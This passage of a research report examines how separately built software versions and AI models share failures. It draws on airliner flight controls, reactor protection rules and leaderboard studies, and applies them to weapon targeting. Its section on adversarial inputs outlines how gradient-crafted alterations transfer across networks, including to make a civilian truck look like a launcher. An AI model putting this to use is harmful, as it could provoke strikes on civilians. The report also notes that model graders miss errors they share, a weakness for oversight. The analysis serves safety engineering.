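Single programs had an average reliability of 0.88. Voting among three programs raised reliability to 0.90, with an effectiveness of 0.43, and voting among five raised it to 0.91, with an effectiveness of 0.44. If the failures had been independent, five programs would have reached roughly 0.95. When all the programs in a vote came from one model, effectiveness was 0.27 for three programs and 0.24 for five. Using different programming languages instead of one raised effectiveness from 0.37 to 0.44, and changing the prompt made almost no difference.

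By these figures, varying the model worked better than any other way to diversify, and some models complement each other much better than others. Votes that combined GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair with the least correlated failures, had an effectiveness of 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. But effectiveness measures only the gain from voting, and a high gain can come from weak programs. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS, had a reliability of 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone had 0.98. This result runs against Hatton's expectation that three ordinary versions would beat one good one. A buyer could have identified GPT-OSS as the best model in advance by testing the models on other problems.

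Nogueira and colleagues found that 72% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance predicts on edge cases, compared with 66% on ordinary tests. Part of this difference may reflect the larger number of edge-case tests, which makes dependence easier to detect. They also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most took the same faulty shortcut, which used overall quantities such as the size of a grid and ignored how the values were arranged on it. Comparing which inputs two versions fail on can therefore make them look more diverse than they are.

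Their baseline treats all tests of the same type as equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee showed that versions fail together more often than this predicts whenever some inputs are harder than others, so part of the shortfall would probably appear with human programmers too. Nogueira and colleagues consider contest problems a best case for independence, because the specifications are clear and the programs self-contained. This is debatable, since a short contest problem may have only two or three sensible solutions, while a larger program gives its developers more room to differ.

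### Contractors with the same tools

Besides its perception model, a weapon contains a good deal of ordinary code, which might convert an object's position in an image into map coordinates, check whether the object is inside a permitted area, or count the votes when several models judge it. An army might buy three different perception models from three contractors, each of which has a coding agent write the surrounding code. The 2026 experiments suggest that this code could contain the same mistake in all three weapons, even if the contractors used different agents and programming languages. The fleet would then share an error despite its mix of perception models.

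Some safety engineers have the same worry about coding agents in general. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a message to a system-safety mailing list about a different paper, Thomas (2026) suggested that several language models may share weaknesses, just as people who were taught similarly do. He hoped for more research before anyone called the technique adequate for safety applications.

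The inference from these experiments to weapons is weak in several places. Neither study covered weapon software or how much of it coding agents write. Contractors also review and test code more thoroughly than the experimenters did, and a test of 11,000 cases would probably have caught the circle mistake. Ron and colleagues generated only one program per combination, so a second run might produce different failure counts. They drew their inputs uniformly at random, whereas real radar data would trigger the faults at a different rate.

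It is also unclear why the agents made the same mistakes. Ron and colleagues list shared training data and overlapping model families as possible causes, but their experiment cannot separate these from the difficulty of the problem. The students in the 1986 experiment shared faults without using language models. If difficulty is the main cause, a contractor gains little protection by employing only human programmers. If shared training is the main cause, adding one human-written version could help more than adding several agents. Putting human-written and agent-written programs in the same vote would help settle this, but neither study did so.

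Newer models may no longer confuse the two circles. In both studies, some of the better models already avoided the most common shared mistakes, so the failure rates will soon be out of date. Models could still share the rarer mistakes that remain, and these would be harder to find by testing.

The experiments with coding agents matter less for the farm truck with pipes in its rack. A perception model mislabels the truck because of the pictures it learned from, and flawless code around the model would not change the label. Research comparing the errors of hundreds of trained language models is closer to this case.

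## Airliner flight controls and reactor protection systems

Knight and Leveson could count shared failures because they had 27 versions and a million test cases. Designers of airliners and nuclear reactors usually have two or three versions, and regulators must approve these systems without a reliable estimate of how often the versions fail together. Both industries still use design diversity, but regulators give them almost no numerical credit for it.

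### A flap may stop but must not run away

In older airliners, rods, cables and pulleys carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, such as the elevators that pitch the nose up or down. In a fly-by-wire airliner, computers read the pilot's inputs and send electrical signals to the actuators that move the surfaces. The computers can fail by sending a bad signal or none. In *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris treat a bad signal as a safety problem and a missing one as an availability problem.

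The Airbus A310, an airliner from the early 1980s, uses digital computers to control its slats and flaps, which reshape the wing for take-off and landing, and its spoilers, which reduce lift. A runaway, in which one of these surfaces moves without a command, could cause a crash, so Airbus had to make runaways "extremely improbable". Regulators interpret this as a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. Losing the use of the flaps was acceptable because it only adds to the crew's work.

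Where a computer can safely stop producing output, two versions can check each other without a third to break ties. Each Airbus flight control computer contains a command channel, which drives the control surface, and a monitoring channel, which independently calculates where the surface should be. Each channel has its own processor, memory, power supply and software. If their results differ by more than a set threshold for long enough, relays disconnect the computer. The threshold must be wide enough to allow for inaccurate sensors and unsynchronised clocks, but narrow enough that the aircraft can tolerate any error below it.

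Bishop compares such a pair with a two-of-three vote. Suppose that each version independently has a 90% chance of being free of faults, and that all faulty versions fail in the same way. The pair is dangerous only if both versions are faulty, which has a 1% chance (0.1 × 0.1). The vote is dangerous if at least two of the three are faulty, which has a 2.8% chance. However, the pair interrupts operation more often, because exactly one version is faulty in 18% of pairs and the system may then shut down unnecessarily.

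### Two kinds of computer on the A320

On the A320, which entered service in 1988, computers control every surface, so it is no longer safe for them all to shut down. *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001) describes a system of five computers, any one of which can fly the aircraft. When one disconnects, another takes over its surfaces. If all five were identical, a single design fault could disconnect them all.

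Airbus therefore uses two types of flight control computer. Thomson-CSF built the two elevator and aileron computers around the 68010 microprocessor. SFENA and Aerospatiale built the three spoiler and elevator computers around the 80186. The two teams worked from different functional specifications, which define what the software must do. Each type also runs different software in its command and monitoring channels, so the aircraft carries four software packages, although one would be enough to perform the functions.

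The first type of computer runs elaborate control laws that use measurements of the aircraft's motion and prevent dangerous manoeuvres such as a stall. The second type has only direct laws, which move a control surface in proportion to how far the pilot moves the stick. Traverse and colleagues consider the second type more robust because it is simpler. On the later A340-600, pitch control passes from the first primary computer to the second, and then to the two simpler secondary computers.

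Airbus gives its two types of flight control computer different tasks and relies on handover between them instead of a vote, so the design is not N-version programming. A mistake in the complex control laws may not appear in the simple ones.

Software tools later replaced some of the programmers. On the A340, a tool generated part of the primary computers' code from the functional specification, using one translator for the command channel and another for the monitoring channel, while people wrote the secondary computers' code by hand. Since the A340-600, Airbus has generated much of the code for both primary and secondary computers automatically, and on the A380 it uses a different tool for each type.

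### Requirements stay in common

A coding tool translates a mistaken specification as accurately as a correct one. Bishop's review describes KFK, an experiment with three versions of a reactor shutdown program, in which only 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 10 of the 18 remaining faults were specification faults. Testing had removed most of the programmers' own errors but few of the specification faults.

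In another reactor experiment, PODS, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a version of a simple protection program. Every fault found by comparing the finished versions came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements, and none from design or coding. Five faults affected one version each, because the teams had interpreted the text differently, and two affected a pair of versions. A later rerun exposed another fault, caused by an incorrect acceptance test, that was common to the programs the researchers had regarded as perfect.

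Airbus reduces ambiguity by writing the specifications for all its flight control computers in a graphical language in which every symbol has a formal definition. Engineers can run the specification in a simulator before any flight code exists. Most of the A320's software specification is a copy of the functional specification, which avoids translation errors. But both types of computer are based on one company's understanding of how the aircraft should fly. If a computer's command and monitoring channels follow the same wrong requirement, their results agree, so the computer doesn't disconnect and the simpler type doesn't take over.

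Traverse and colleagues report that the number of electronic component suppliers has shrunk, so two teams that choose their parts independently are increasingly likely to choose some of the same ones. Airbus used to rely on "random" dissimilarity, meaning differences that arose without coordination. Its two teams now have to decide together to use different components, whereas Knight and Leveson forbade their students to discuss the work. An army that buys targeting models from separate contractors would face the same problem of accidental overlap in datasets and pre-trained networks, which the contractors might not wish to disclose.

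### What Airbus gains from dissimilarity

Certification rules for large airliners require a strict development process for software and hardware. According to Traverse and colleagues, the rules do not clearly require a system to tolerate design faults unless the manufacturer wants to reduce its development effort. Any credit for diversity would therefore be a less demanding process, but Airbus does not take that credit. Briere and colleagues call diversity an additional precaution that does not lower the quality required of each program.

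Airbus does not put a number on the benefit of separately written programs. Its safety assessment calculates probabilities for physical faults, such as a short circuit, but treats design faults qualitatively. It therefore does not multiply the programs' failure rates to meet the one-in-a-billion target, a method the launch interceptor experiment showed to be unsafe. The A320 also has a mechanical back-up for the rudder and the horizontal stabiliser, and in its slides Airbus (2004) claims no certification credit for the back-up system either.

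Briere and colleagues acknowledge the one-off development cost of dissimilarity but give no figure. Testing may recover some of this cost, because engineers can compare the versions' outputs instead of working out each correct answer by hand. In a rerun of PODS, this method found 31 of the 33 distinct faults, and one of the other two may not have been a fault.

Airbus fly-by-wire aircraft had flown more than 40 million hours by the time Traverse and colleagues wrote. They describe two flights on which dissimilarity helped, because one type of computer failed and the other remained available. On an A320, the air conditioning failed and the temperature rose until both elevator and aileron computers shut down, because one batch contained a component that could not withstand the specified temperature range. On an A340, an unusual failure of a single hardware component disabled all three primary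 computers until a reset restored them.

These are real common-mode failures, and if all the computers had been identical, the crew could have been left with only the back-up. But both failures began in hardware, so neither shows that separately written software has caught a software mistake in flight. Separately written software is the part of the Airbus approach most like a fleet of different targeting models.

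### One source program on the Boeing 777

*Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (Yeh, 1998) describes triple redundancy in all of the aircraft's flight control hardware, covering the computing system, electrical power, hydraulic power and communication paths. Boeing appears to have diversified the software much less than Airbus did. Garlington (1996), a Lockheed engineer, wrote in a newsgroup message headed *Re: Ada / Boeing 777* that the aircraft used one source program, which three different compilers translated into machine instructions for three different processors. He was writing from memory about another company's aircraft, so his account is weaker evidence than the Airbus engineers' description of their own.

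This arrangement protects against faults in a processor or compiler, which programmers can do little to detect by rereading their own code. One widely used microprocessor of the 1990s, for example, had a design error in its floating-point unit. The arrangement does not protect against a mistake in the 777's source program or its requirements, which would be present in all three computers.

Garlington did not give Boeing's reason. He thought that differences in code matter little, citing Knight and Leveson's work and his own experience. Someone who agreed with him could reasonably spend the resources for two extra source programs on checking one more thoroughly. The Airbus service record does not refute his opinion, since both incidents involved hardware, or confirm it, since a software fault that dissimilar programs masked might have gone unreported.

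### Reactor protection and the US rules

A reactor protection system measures conditions in the plant and shuts the reactor down, or "trips" it, when they leave safe limits. Failing to trip is dangerous, whereas a needless trip costs money but is safe. Two diverse systems should therefore each be able to trip the reactor alone. Bishop describes this arrangement in CANDU, a Canadian reactor design, where two different computer systems trigger separate shutdown mechanisms with no vote between them. A weapon that attacks only when two models agree follows the opposite rule, because its dangerous failure is a mistaken attack.

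Reactors can also use functional diversity, meaning different physical ways to achieve safety. Shutdown rods, borated water and a concrete containment all limit an accident, and each has a different design. When a specification may be wrong, Bishop considers functional diversity better than writing several programs to that specification.

Shared failures in protection systems have been a concern since the mid-1960s. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls them common-cause failures. Plants usually have several redundant channels, but identical software in all of them can turn one design error into a failure of the whole system. One of the NRC's general design criteria requires diversity in component design and principles of operation "to the extent practical". In 1993 the NRC adopted a four-point policy for digital systems, which it revised in 2023. Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of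 Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, set out the staff's case for the change, and Veil (2023), in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, issued the new text. The main differences are:

| Question | 1993 policy | Policy since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| How must an applicant analyse each possible common-mode failure? | With best-estimate methods, which use realistic assumptions | With best-estimate methods, a risk-informed approach, or both |
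| What if the failure could disable a safety function? | The plant needs a diverse means of performing the same function or a different one | The plant needs a diverse means, unless the applicant shows that other measures are adequate or that the failure is not risk significant |
| Must the control room have diverse displays and manual controls? | Yes | Yes, or a different approach with a commensurate level of safety |

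Under the policy, the diverse means can be a second system that performs the same function, a different function that deals with the accident, or manual action by operators if they have enough time. A diverse system need not meet the full standard for safety equipment if it is good enough to work reliably under the conditions in question. In every case the applicant must document why the same cause is unlikely to disable both the diverse means and the original system. The NRC staff's guidance refers to a separate report, which draws on international standards, for detailed strategies.

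Diversity is thus now one of several options rather than a requirement. Dorman argued that digital design processes and risk assessment had matured enough to allow this. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, wanted a risk-informed option for control-room equipment too. The staff thought that impractical, because operators would need independent displays and controls to perform critical safety functions by hand after a digital failure. The commissioners nevertheless allowed alternatives in the version they approved.

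For the most important systems, at least, an applicant can't claim that good design has made a common-mode failure rare. Dorman wrote that experience was insufficient to quantify the probability of such failures with confidence. Applicants also could not use plant risk models to compare digital design techniques. They must instead use a bounding assessment, in which they assign the failure a deliberately pessimistic probability and calculate how much the risk of core damage or a large release of radioactivity would rise. If the increase is small, they can argue that the plant does not need a diverse means. This argument relies on the rest of the plant being able to cope with the failure, whatever the quality of the software.

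The main and diverse systems still share the plant's safety analysis. Under the best-estimate method, the applicant has to show adequate diversity for each event evaluated in that analysis. An accident missing from the analysis could defeat both systems, although functional diversity and manual controls would give some protection.

In *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, a study for the NRC, Liu and Ma (2026) describe common-cause failures and robust reliability estimates as continuing challenges. Analysts can sort digital failures by type using US plant records, but the records often lack the causes, running hours and numbers of demands needed to calculate failure rates. Plants therefore still lack a dependable beta factor for their software, despite their service experience.

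The rules are also still changing. The NRC staff's revised review guidance, *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), implements the new policy. The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposes a binding requirement to address common-cause failures that could defeat a safety system, but leaves the choice of method to guidance. In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a much wider overhaul of reactor licensing, with more flexible, risk-informed requirements.

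### What does not carry over to targeting

A flight control computer has a defined correct output. The monitoring channel can compare two elevator positions, and engineers can calculate how large a difference the aircraft will tolerate. Target labels such as "farm truck" and "rocket launcher" have no comparable scale on which a small difference is harmless. In reactor protection, Bishop notes that either a trip or no trip would be acceptable in borderline conditions, and a discrepancy causes only a short delay. When two targeting models disagree about a truck that looks somewhat like a launcher, acting on one of the answers may kill the driver.

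The correct output of flight control or reactor protection software also comes from a specification that engineers can write down, simulate and check. Nobody has a formal definition that separates every civilian truck from every rocket launcher. A targeting model instead relies on a list of classes and a set of labelled pictures, and both leave cases out. PODS suggests that teams with an incomplete specification sometimes fill the same gap in the same way, even when their work is otherwise good. Ordinary weapon code, such as a check that a target lies inside a permitted area, has a definable correct answer, so the Airbus approach transfers to it much more readily than to the perception model.

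Airliners also operate within limits that their instruments can measure. If a computer's inputs lie far outside the certified range, an Airbus falls back to a simple control law that uses only the positions of the stick and surfaces. A perception model has no equally reliable warning that its inputs are unfamiliar, since networks can give high scores to objects they never saw in training. An enemy can also disguise launchers as trucks, and civilians can load their trucks in new ways or flee in vehicles that were rare in the training pictures. Tens of millions of flight hours are evidence about an Airbus's next flight because the job is much the same, but a targeting model's record in one war is weaker evidence about the next.

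The A310's fallback partly works for a munition, which can hold its fire much as the flaps can stop. But the munition holds fire only when its models disagree, so this doesn't catch errors they share. If the models often disagree over real targets, commanders will also have a reason to loosen the rule. When a weapon defends a ship or a city against missiles, people may die if it holds fire, so its designers face a problem closer to the A320's than the A310's.

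Airbus solved that problem with a simpler computer that could still fly the aircraft. Recognising a truck has no obvious equivalent, because a simpler classifier is not generally safer. A human operator is the closest candidate. The NRC accepts manual action as a diverse means, but it expects the operator to have enough time to act and displays that are unlikely to fail from the same cause. An operator who sees the truck only through the munition's own camera, a few seconds before impact, has neither an independent display nor enough time.

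## Hundreds of models that make the same mistakes

Airbus and the US nuclear regulator had too few versions of any one system to measure how often separately built versions fail together. There are hundreds of language models, and public leaderboards record how each of them answered the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used these records to test whether models from different companies make different mistakes. Answering exam questions is very different from identifying farm trucks, but armies do not enter their targeting models in public leaderboards.

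### The same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues used models' answers from two leaderboards. One, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, covered 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most of which had ten options. The other, Stanford University's HELM, covered 71 models, including some by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 14,042 questions with four options each. For every pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They ignored correct answers because two good models agree on most questions simply by being right.

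If two models both get a four-option question wrong and each picks its wrong answer at random, they will match a third of the time. On HELM, the average pair matched 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, the average pair matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM matched more often than chance. Random picking is a weak baseline, though, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

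The measure also leaves out how often both models fail. An alternative in the paper's appendix comes closer to the shared fraction. On both leaderboards, an average pair of models from different companies gives the same wrong answer on about 24% of the questions that at least one of them gets wrong. If two targeting models behaved like this, about a quarter of the objects that either one mislabelled would get the same wrong label from both. Different wrong labels can be just as dangerous if both are on the target list. If one model labels a truck as a tank and another labels it as a rocket launcher, both identify it as a target.

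### Company, architecture and accuracy

Kim and colleagues then used a regression, which estimates how much each characteristic of a pair adds to its agreement rate when the others stay the same. In simplified form, it is:

agreement = base rate + b × (same company) + c × (same architecture) + d × A1 + e × A2 + f × A1 × A2

A1 and A2 are the accuracies of the two models, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The estimates were:

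| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (average accuracy, nothing in common) | 0.398 | 0.602 |
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 |
| Same architecture | +0.076 | no data |
| One model more accurate by one standard deviation | about +0.014 | about +0.055 |
| Extra when both are more accurate by one standard deviation | +0.023 | +0.026 |

On HELM, the expected agreement is 0.62 for two average models from the same company and 0.74 for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy. On Hugging Face, sharing an architecture matters more than one standard deviation of accuracy. At two standard deviations, however, the formula gives about 0.54 for models with nothing else in common, compared with 0.47 for average models with the same architecture. The formula explains only 34% of the variation between pairs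 on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM, so it cannot replace testing a particular pair.

Google's text-unicorn and the company Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both failed about 22% of the HELM questions, and on 99.87% of those they gave the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models. The match is hard to explain unless they share a common ancestor or training data, but an outside buyer has no way to check whether they do.

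Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure, which adjusts for accuracy and accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer. They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. One plausible reason is that better models no longer make the errors peculiar to themselves, so the errors left are on questions that are hard for every model. Some of these questions may even have a wrong answer key, in which case two models that both answer correctly are counted as sharing an error.

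### Buying the best model from each vendor

An army that wants a mixed fleet might hold a competition and buy the most accurate model from each of three contractors. If targeting models resemble language models, this selects the models whose errors are most alike, and using different contractors does little to offset that similarity.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring in which language models scored applicants and each firm interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75 to the power of 20) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. The share was somewhat higher when the firms used the newest models from five different companies, and much higher when all firms used one model. An applicant whom every firm rejects is like a truck that every model mislabels, but some applicants were unsuitable, so not all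 of the 20% are errors.

The newest models also gave the firms the best hires. An army faces the same conflict, because a less accurate model adds wrongful engagements. In the example of the 90 munitions, each of the three models has a 10% chance of the blind spot. Replacing one with a more unusual model that has a 16% chance would raise expected wrongful engagements from 9 to 10.8.

Disagreement between models is a poor guide for a buyer. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) examines 4,060 groups of three language models that voted on answers. The more the members disagreed, the less the group gained from voting (the correlation was −0.67), because disagreement was mostly a sign that some members were weak. Among groups of similar accuracy, the correlation became weakly positive, though for some measures of diversity it depended on the statistical method.

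Pairwise comparisons can also miss the failures that matter most. Suppose each of three targeting models mislabels 10 of 100 test pictures, and every pair has 2 errors in common. If all three mislabel the same 2 pictures, a two-of-three vote fails on 2 pictures. If each pair shares a different 2, all three never mislabel the same picture, but the vote fails on 6. The pairwise figures are the same in both cases. The worst outcome for a mixed fleet, in which every munition attacks, is possible only in the first case.

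*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from the newest commercial models to small open ones. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted only 2.3%. With only 17 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and the preprint comes from a single author at a company. Chen's smaller test of 15 models also found that, on a mixture of tasks, errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same provider (0.53) than between models from different providers (0.46).

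Testing can hide shared errors too. When Kim and colleagues used one language model to grade others, it overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. An army that used an existing model to label its test images would similarly miss the errors that candidate models shared with that model.

### Does the excess depend on the baseline?

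When many users depend on the same model, data or supplier, researchers often call it a monoculture. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that measurements of monoculture depend on how much agreement the analyst chooses to expect from independent models. Nikhil Garg also co-authored the study by Kim and colleagues.

If two models have accuracies p1 and p2 and all questions are equally hard, the expected agreement on whether they get a question right is:

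p1 × p2 + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2)

If two models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 58% of questions. Now suppose that half of the questions are so easy that every model gets them right, and that on the other half each model has a 40% chance of being right, independently of the others. Both models are still right 70% of the time, but they now agree on all of the easy half and 52% of the hard half, or 76% overall. An analyst who ignored difficulty would find 18 percentage points of "excess" agreement between two unrelated models. Eckhardt and Lee made the same point about software.

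Jo and colleagues therefore estimated each question's difficulty with item response theory, a method from exam psychology in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the person's (or model's) ability and the question's difficulty. On HELM, most of the excess disappeared and some strongly positive correlations became slightly negative. On Hugging Face, the excess shrank, but the models still fell into clusters that matched their developers and model families. Differences in subject knowledge did not explain the clusters.

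The correction has its own weakness, because the analyst has to estimate difficulty from the same models' answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, the models appeared independent, since every question they all failed counted as hard. When they added other companies' models, the correlation reappeared. They saw the same pattern with 40 random forests (models that combine many decision trees) trained to predict people's incomes. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They leave open whether HELM's models are independent or so alike that their shared mistakes make questions look difficult.

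A baseline problem also affects a more striking figure. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 he cites for human forecasters. He defined error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors by this definition, so part of the 0.77 comes from events that were hard to predict.

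The objection does not invalidate the raw counts of shared errors. The driver of the farm truck is in the same danger whether three models mislabel the truck because it is hard to recognise or because they were developed from the same earlier model. The army needs to know the cause, though, because a new supplier helps mainly with inherited errors. The clusters on Hugging Face suggest that some shared errors are inherited, so it would be worth asking contractors which pre-trained models they started from.

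### Ten classifiers and one field

Image recognition is closer to targeting, but the comparisons are much smaller. In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) trained ten kinds of model on the same pixels from one aerial scene of farmland, recorded in 204 wavelength bands. The models had to assign each pixel to one of 16 types of land cover. The models ranged from a classical support vector machine and a random forest to a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

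The models differed widely in accuracy but made many of the same mistakes. The average overlap between two models' sets of misclassified pixels was 0.47, and it rose to 0.54 among the four best, which belonged to four different families. In one training run, all ten models misclassified 1,779 of the 39,191 test pixels. Even if each model had misclassified 30% of the pixels, the expected number misclassified by all ten would have been less than one if their errors were independent. In 83% of the wrong answers on those 1,779 pixels, a model mistook class 8 for class 15, and the opposite mistake was rare. Every model misclassified the same 1,156 pixels in all five training runs.

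Faghih and colleagues conclude that the two classes look too similar in the recorded wavelengths for any of the models to separate them. Changing the architecture would not help a munition either if a truck's pipes and a launcher's tubes looked the same in its camera. The study covers only one scene, and all ten models learned from the same data, so it can't show how different training data would have changed the results.

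The models scored much higher when the researchers tested them on randomly chosen pixels, many of them right next to training pixels, than when the test and training pixels were kept apart. Separating the pixels also moved one model from third place to eighth. An army that tests models on pictures from the same flights as the training pictures could therefore choose the wrong one.

Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, found more variety in the errors of seven models trained on the same 2,000 small photographs of everyday objects. Two convolutional networks, the standard design for images before transformers, made errors that were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly with those of the other models. Two tree-based models also made similar errors. However, the researchers had not tried to make the models accurate, and simpler models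 such as logistic regression are unlikely to be used in a weapon. If contractors all offer the same type of network, an army would be choosing among models that make similar errors. Li and colleagues also warn that a defect in a foundation model, a large general model that many products are adapted from, is likely to pass to all those products.

People's errors differ more. Vision researchers compare two observers by their error consistency:

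error consistency = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

"Agreement" here means that two observers are both right or both wrong, and the measure is 1 if they always fail on the same pictures. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for people compared with vision models. If an operator and a targeting model each mislabelled 10% of objects, these values would mean that both were wrong on 2.4% to 5.1% of objects. Independent errors would give 1%, and identical errors 10%. This translation is rough because the measure depends on how accurate the two observers are, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) discusses.

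Asking the same model again adds little. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tests whether models that take both pictures and text can follow paths through an image and report a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of one model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model, although a great many sequences were possible.

### What an ensemble gains from disagreement

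Engineers can also train the same network design several times. Each copy starts from different random weights and sees the training pictures in a different order, so the copies end up slightly different. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) describes how such a deep ensemble averages its members' scores for each class. It cites experiments in which five members did significantly better than one, but going beyond ten added little. Each member needs its own weights and computation, which is a burden on a small drone.

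Adding more models doesn't help if they all give the same answer, since their average is that same answer. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tests a method that saves computing resources by having the members of an ensemble share most of their weights. On handwritten digits, the members hardly ever disagreed and the ensemble behaved much like one network, while separately trained networks disagreed substantially.

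Forcing networks to disagree does not work well either. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) reports that an ensemble can beat its members only if they disagree, but Abe and colleagues found in 2023 that training powerful networks to disagree can make the ensemble worse. The training penalty pushes the members apart on every image, including those they would have got right. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) reports a similar result for models that generate images. Extra diversity alone did not improve the ensemble, and members trained on parts of the data did not beat one model trained on all of it. This is weaker evidence because generating images is a different task from recognising them.

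An ensemble is most useful for finding answers that depend on chance differences in training. Models that are equally good overall can disagree about a particular case, and *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) proposes that an ensemble should abstain when they do, which leaves some cases undecided. A munition could likewise hold its fire when its models disagree, but this would not catch a mistake that all of them had learned from the same images.

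### Inputs that fool several models

An enemy can also look for shared errors deliberately. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to make a model err. With access to a network, an attacker can calculate how the score for the correct class would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. These values together form the gradient, and they give the direction in which to alter the picture. Each change may be too small for a person to notice, but thousands of them add up. The effect of the same alteration on a second network is roughly:

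change in score ≈ length of the second network's gradient × size of the alteration × cosine of the angle between the two gradients

In a picture with 100,000 pixels, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a cosine close to zero. If two networks' gradients were unrelated, an alteration made against one would therefore hardly affect the other. Alterations often do transfer, because networks that learn from similar pictures rely on similar features, so their gradients point partly the same way. If two models both treat a row of parallel tubes as a sign of a launcher, a pattern that suggests tubes raises the launcher score in both.

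An attacker without the weapon's own model can therefore train substitutes on public pictures, craft an alteration that fools all of them, and expect it to fool some models he has never seen. Li and colleagues cite research in which diverse ensembles resisted such attacks better, so variety has some value here. On a battlefield, the attacker also has to paint the alteration on a real object, where it must work from many distances and angles. Most attackers would want a launcher to pass for a truck, which doesn't directly endanger truck drivers. But the same technique could make a truck pass for a launcher if somebody wanted to provoke a strike on civilians.

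### Training models to err differently

In theory, retraining can fix some shared errors but not others. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines how likely several models trained on one dataset are to all fail on a given input. If a model's error on that input comes from randomness in training, fresh training runs can remove most of the joint failures.

Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for replicable learners, which are training methods that very probably produce the same model from two different samples of data if they use the same random numbers. The model depends mainly on the random numbers and little on which pictures were in the sample, so new random numbers help nearly as much as new data.

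No retraining helps when the fault lies in the data. If a kind of object makes up a proportion p of all objects, the chance that a dataset of N random pictures contains none is:

(1 − p) to the power of N

Suppose that pipe trucks are one in 1,000 vehicles, and that a model mislabels them unless its training data contains at least one. A dataset of 1,000 pictures has a 37% chance of containing none, in which case every model trained on it mislabels pipe trucks. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 pictures, and 0.1% takes about 6,900. Cohen and colleagues prove that for some inputs, the amount of data has to grow with the logarithm of the safety factor, whatever the training method.

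Suppose three contractors collect 1,000 pictures each. If they keep their data separate, each model has a 37% chance of having the blind spot, and there is a 5% chance that all three have it. If they pool the 3,000 pictures, the chance that all three have it is also 5%, but otherwise none of them does. If 90 munitions each meet one such truck, the expected number of wrongful engagements is 33 with separate data and 4.5 with pooled data. Keeping the data separate does not make the worst case less likely here, and it makes the average much worse.

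The comparison changes if some of the pictures are mislabelled. If one contractor's staff have labelled pipe trucks as launchers, pooling the data passes the mistake to all three models, while keeping the datasets separate confines it to one.

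## Five object detectors and the choice of a voting rule

An army that puts several models in one weapon needs a rule for combining their outputs into a decision. The weapon could attack if any model detects a target, if most do, or only if all do. The software experiments used a two-of-three vote because each output was either right or wrong. A targeting model can make two kinds of error: it can label a civilian truck as a launcher, or it can miss a real launcher. A voting rule that makes one error rarer usually makes the other more common.

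In driving research, Nagao and Machida (2026) compared voting rules in detail in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*. They combined up to five object detectors, which are models that draw a box around each object in a picture and label it.

### Two bounds and three rules

The pictures came from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that supplies the true position of every object. Nagao and Machida took 2,000 pictures with a camera on a simulated car and ran five detectors with different architectures on them: YOLOv8n, RT-DETR, RetinaNet, FCOS and SSD. A detection counted as correct if the overlap between its box and the true box was at least half of the area that the two boxes covered together. A detector made an error if it missed an object or reported one that was not there. For each picture, the researchers calculated two numbers:

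upper bound = 1 − (objects that every detector gets wrong / all objects)

lower bound = 1 − (objects that at least one detector gets wrong / all objects)

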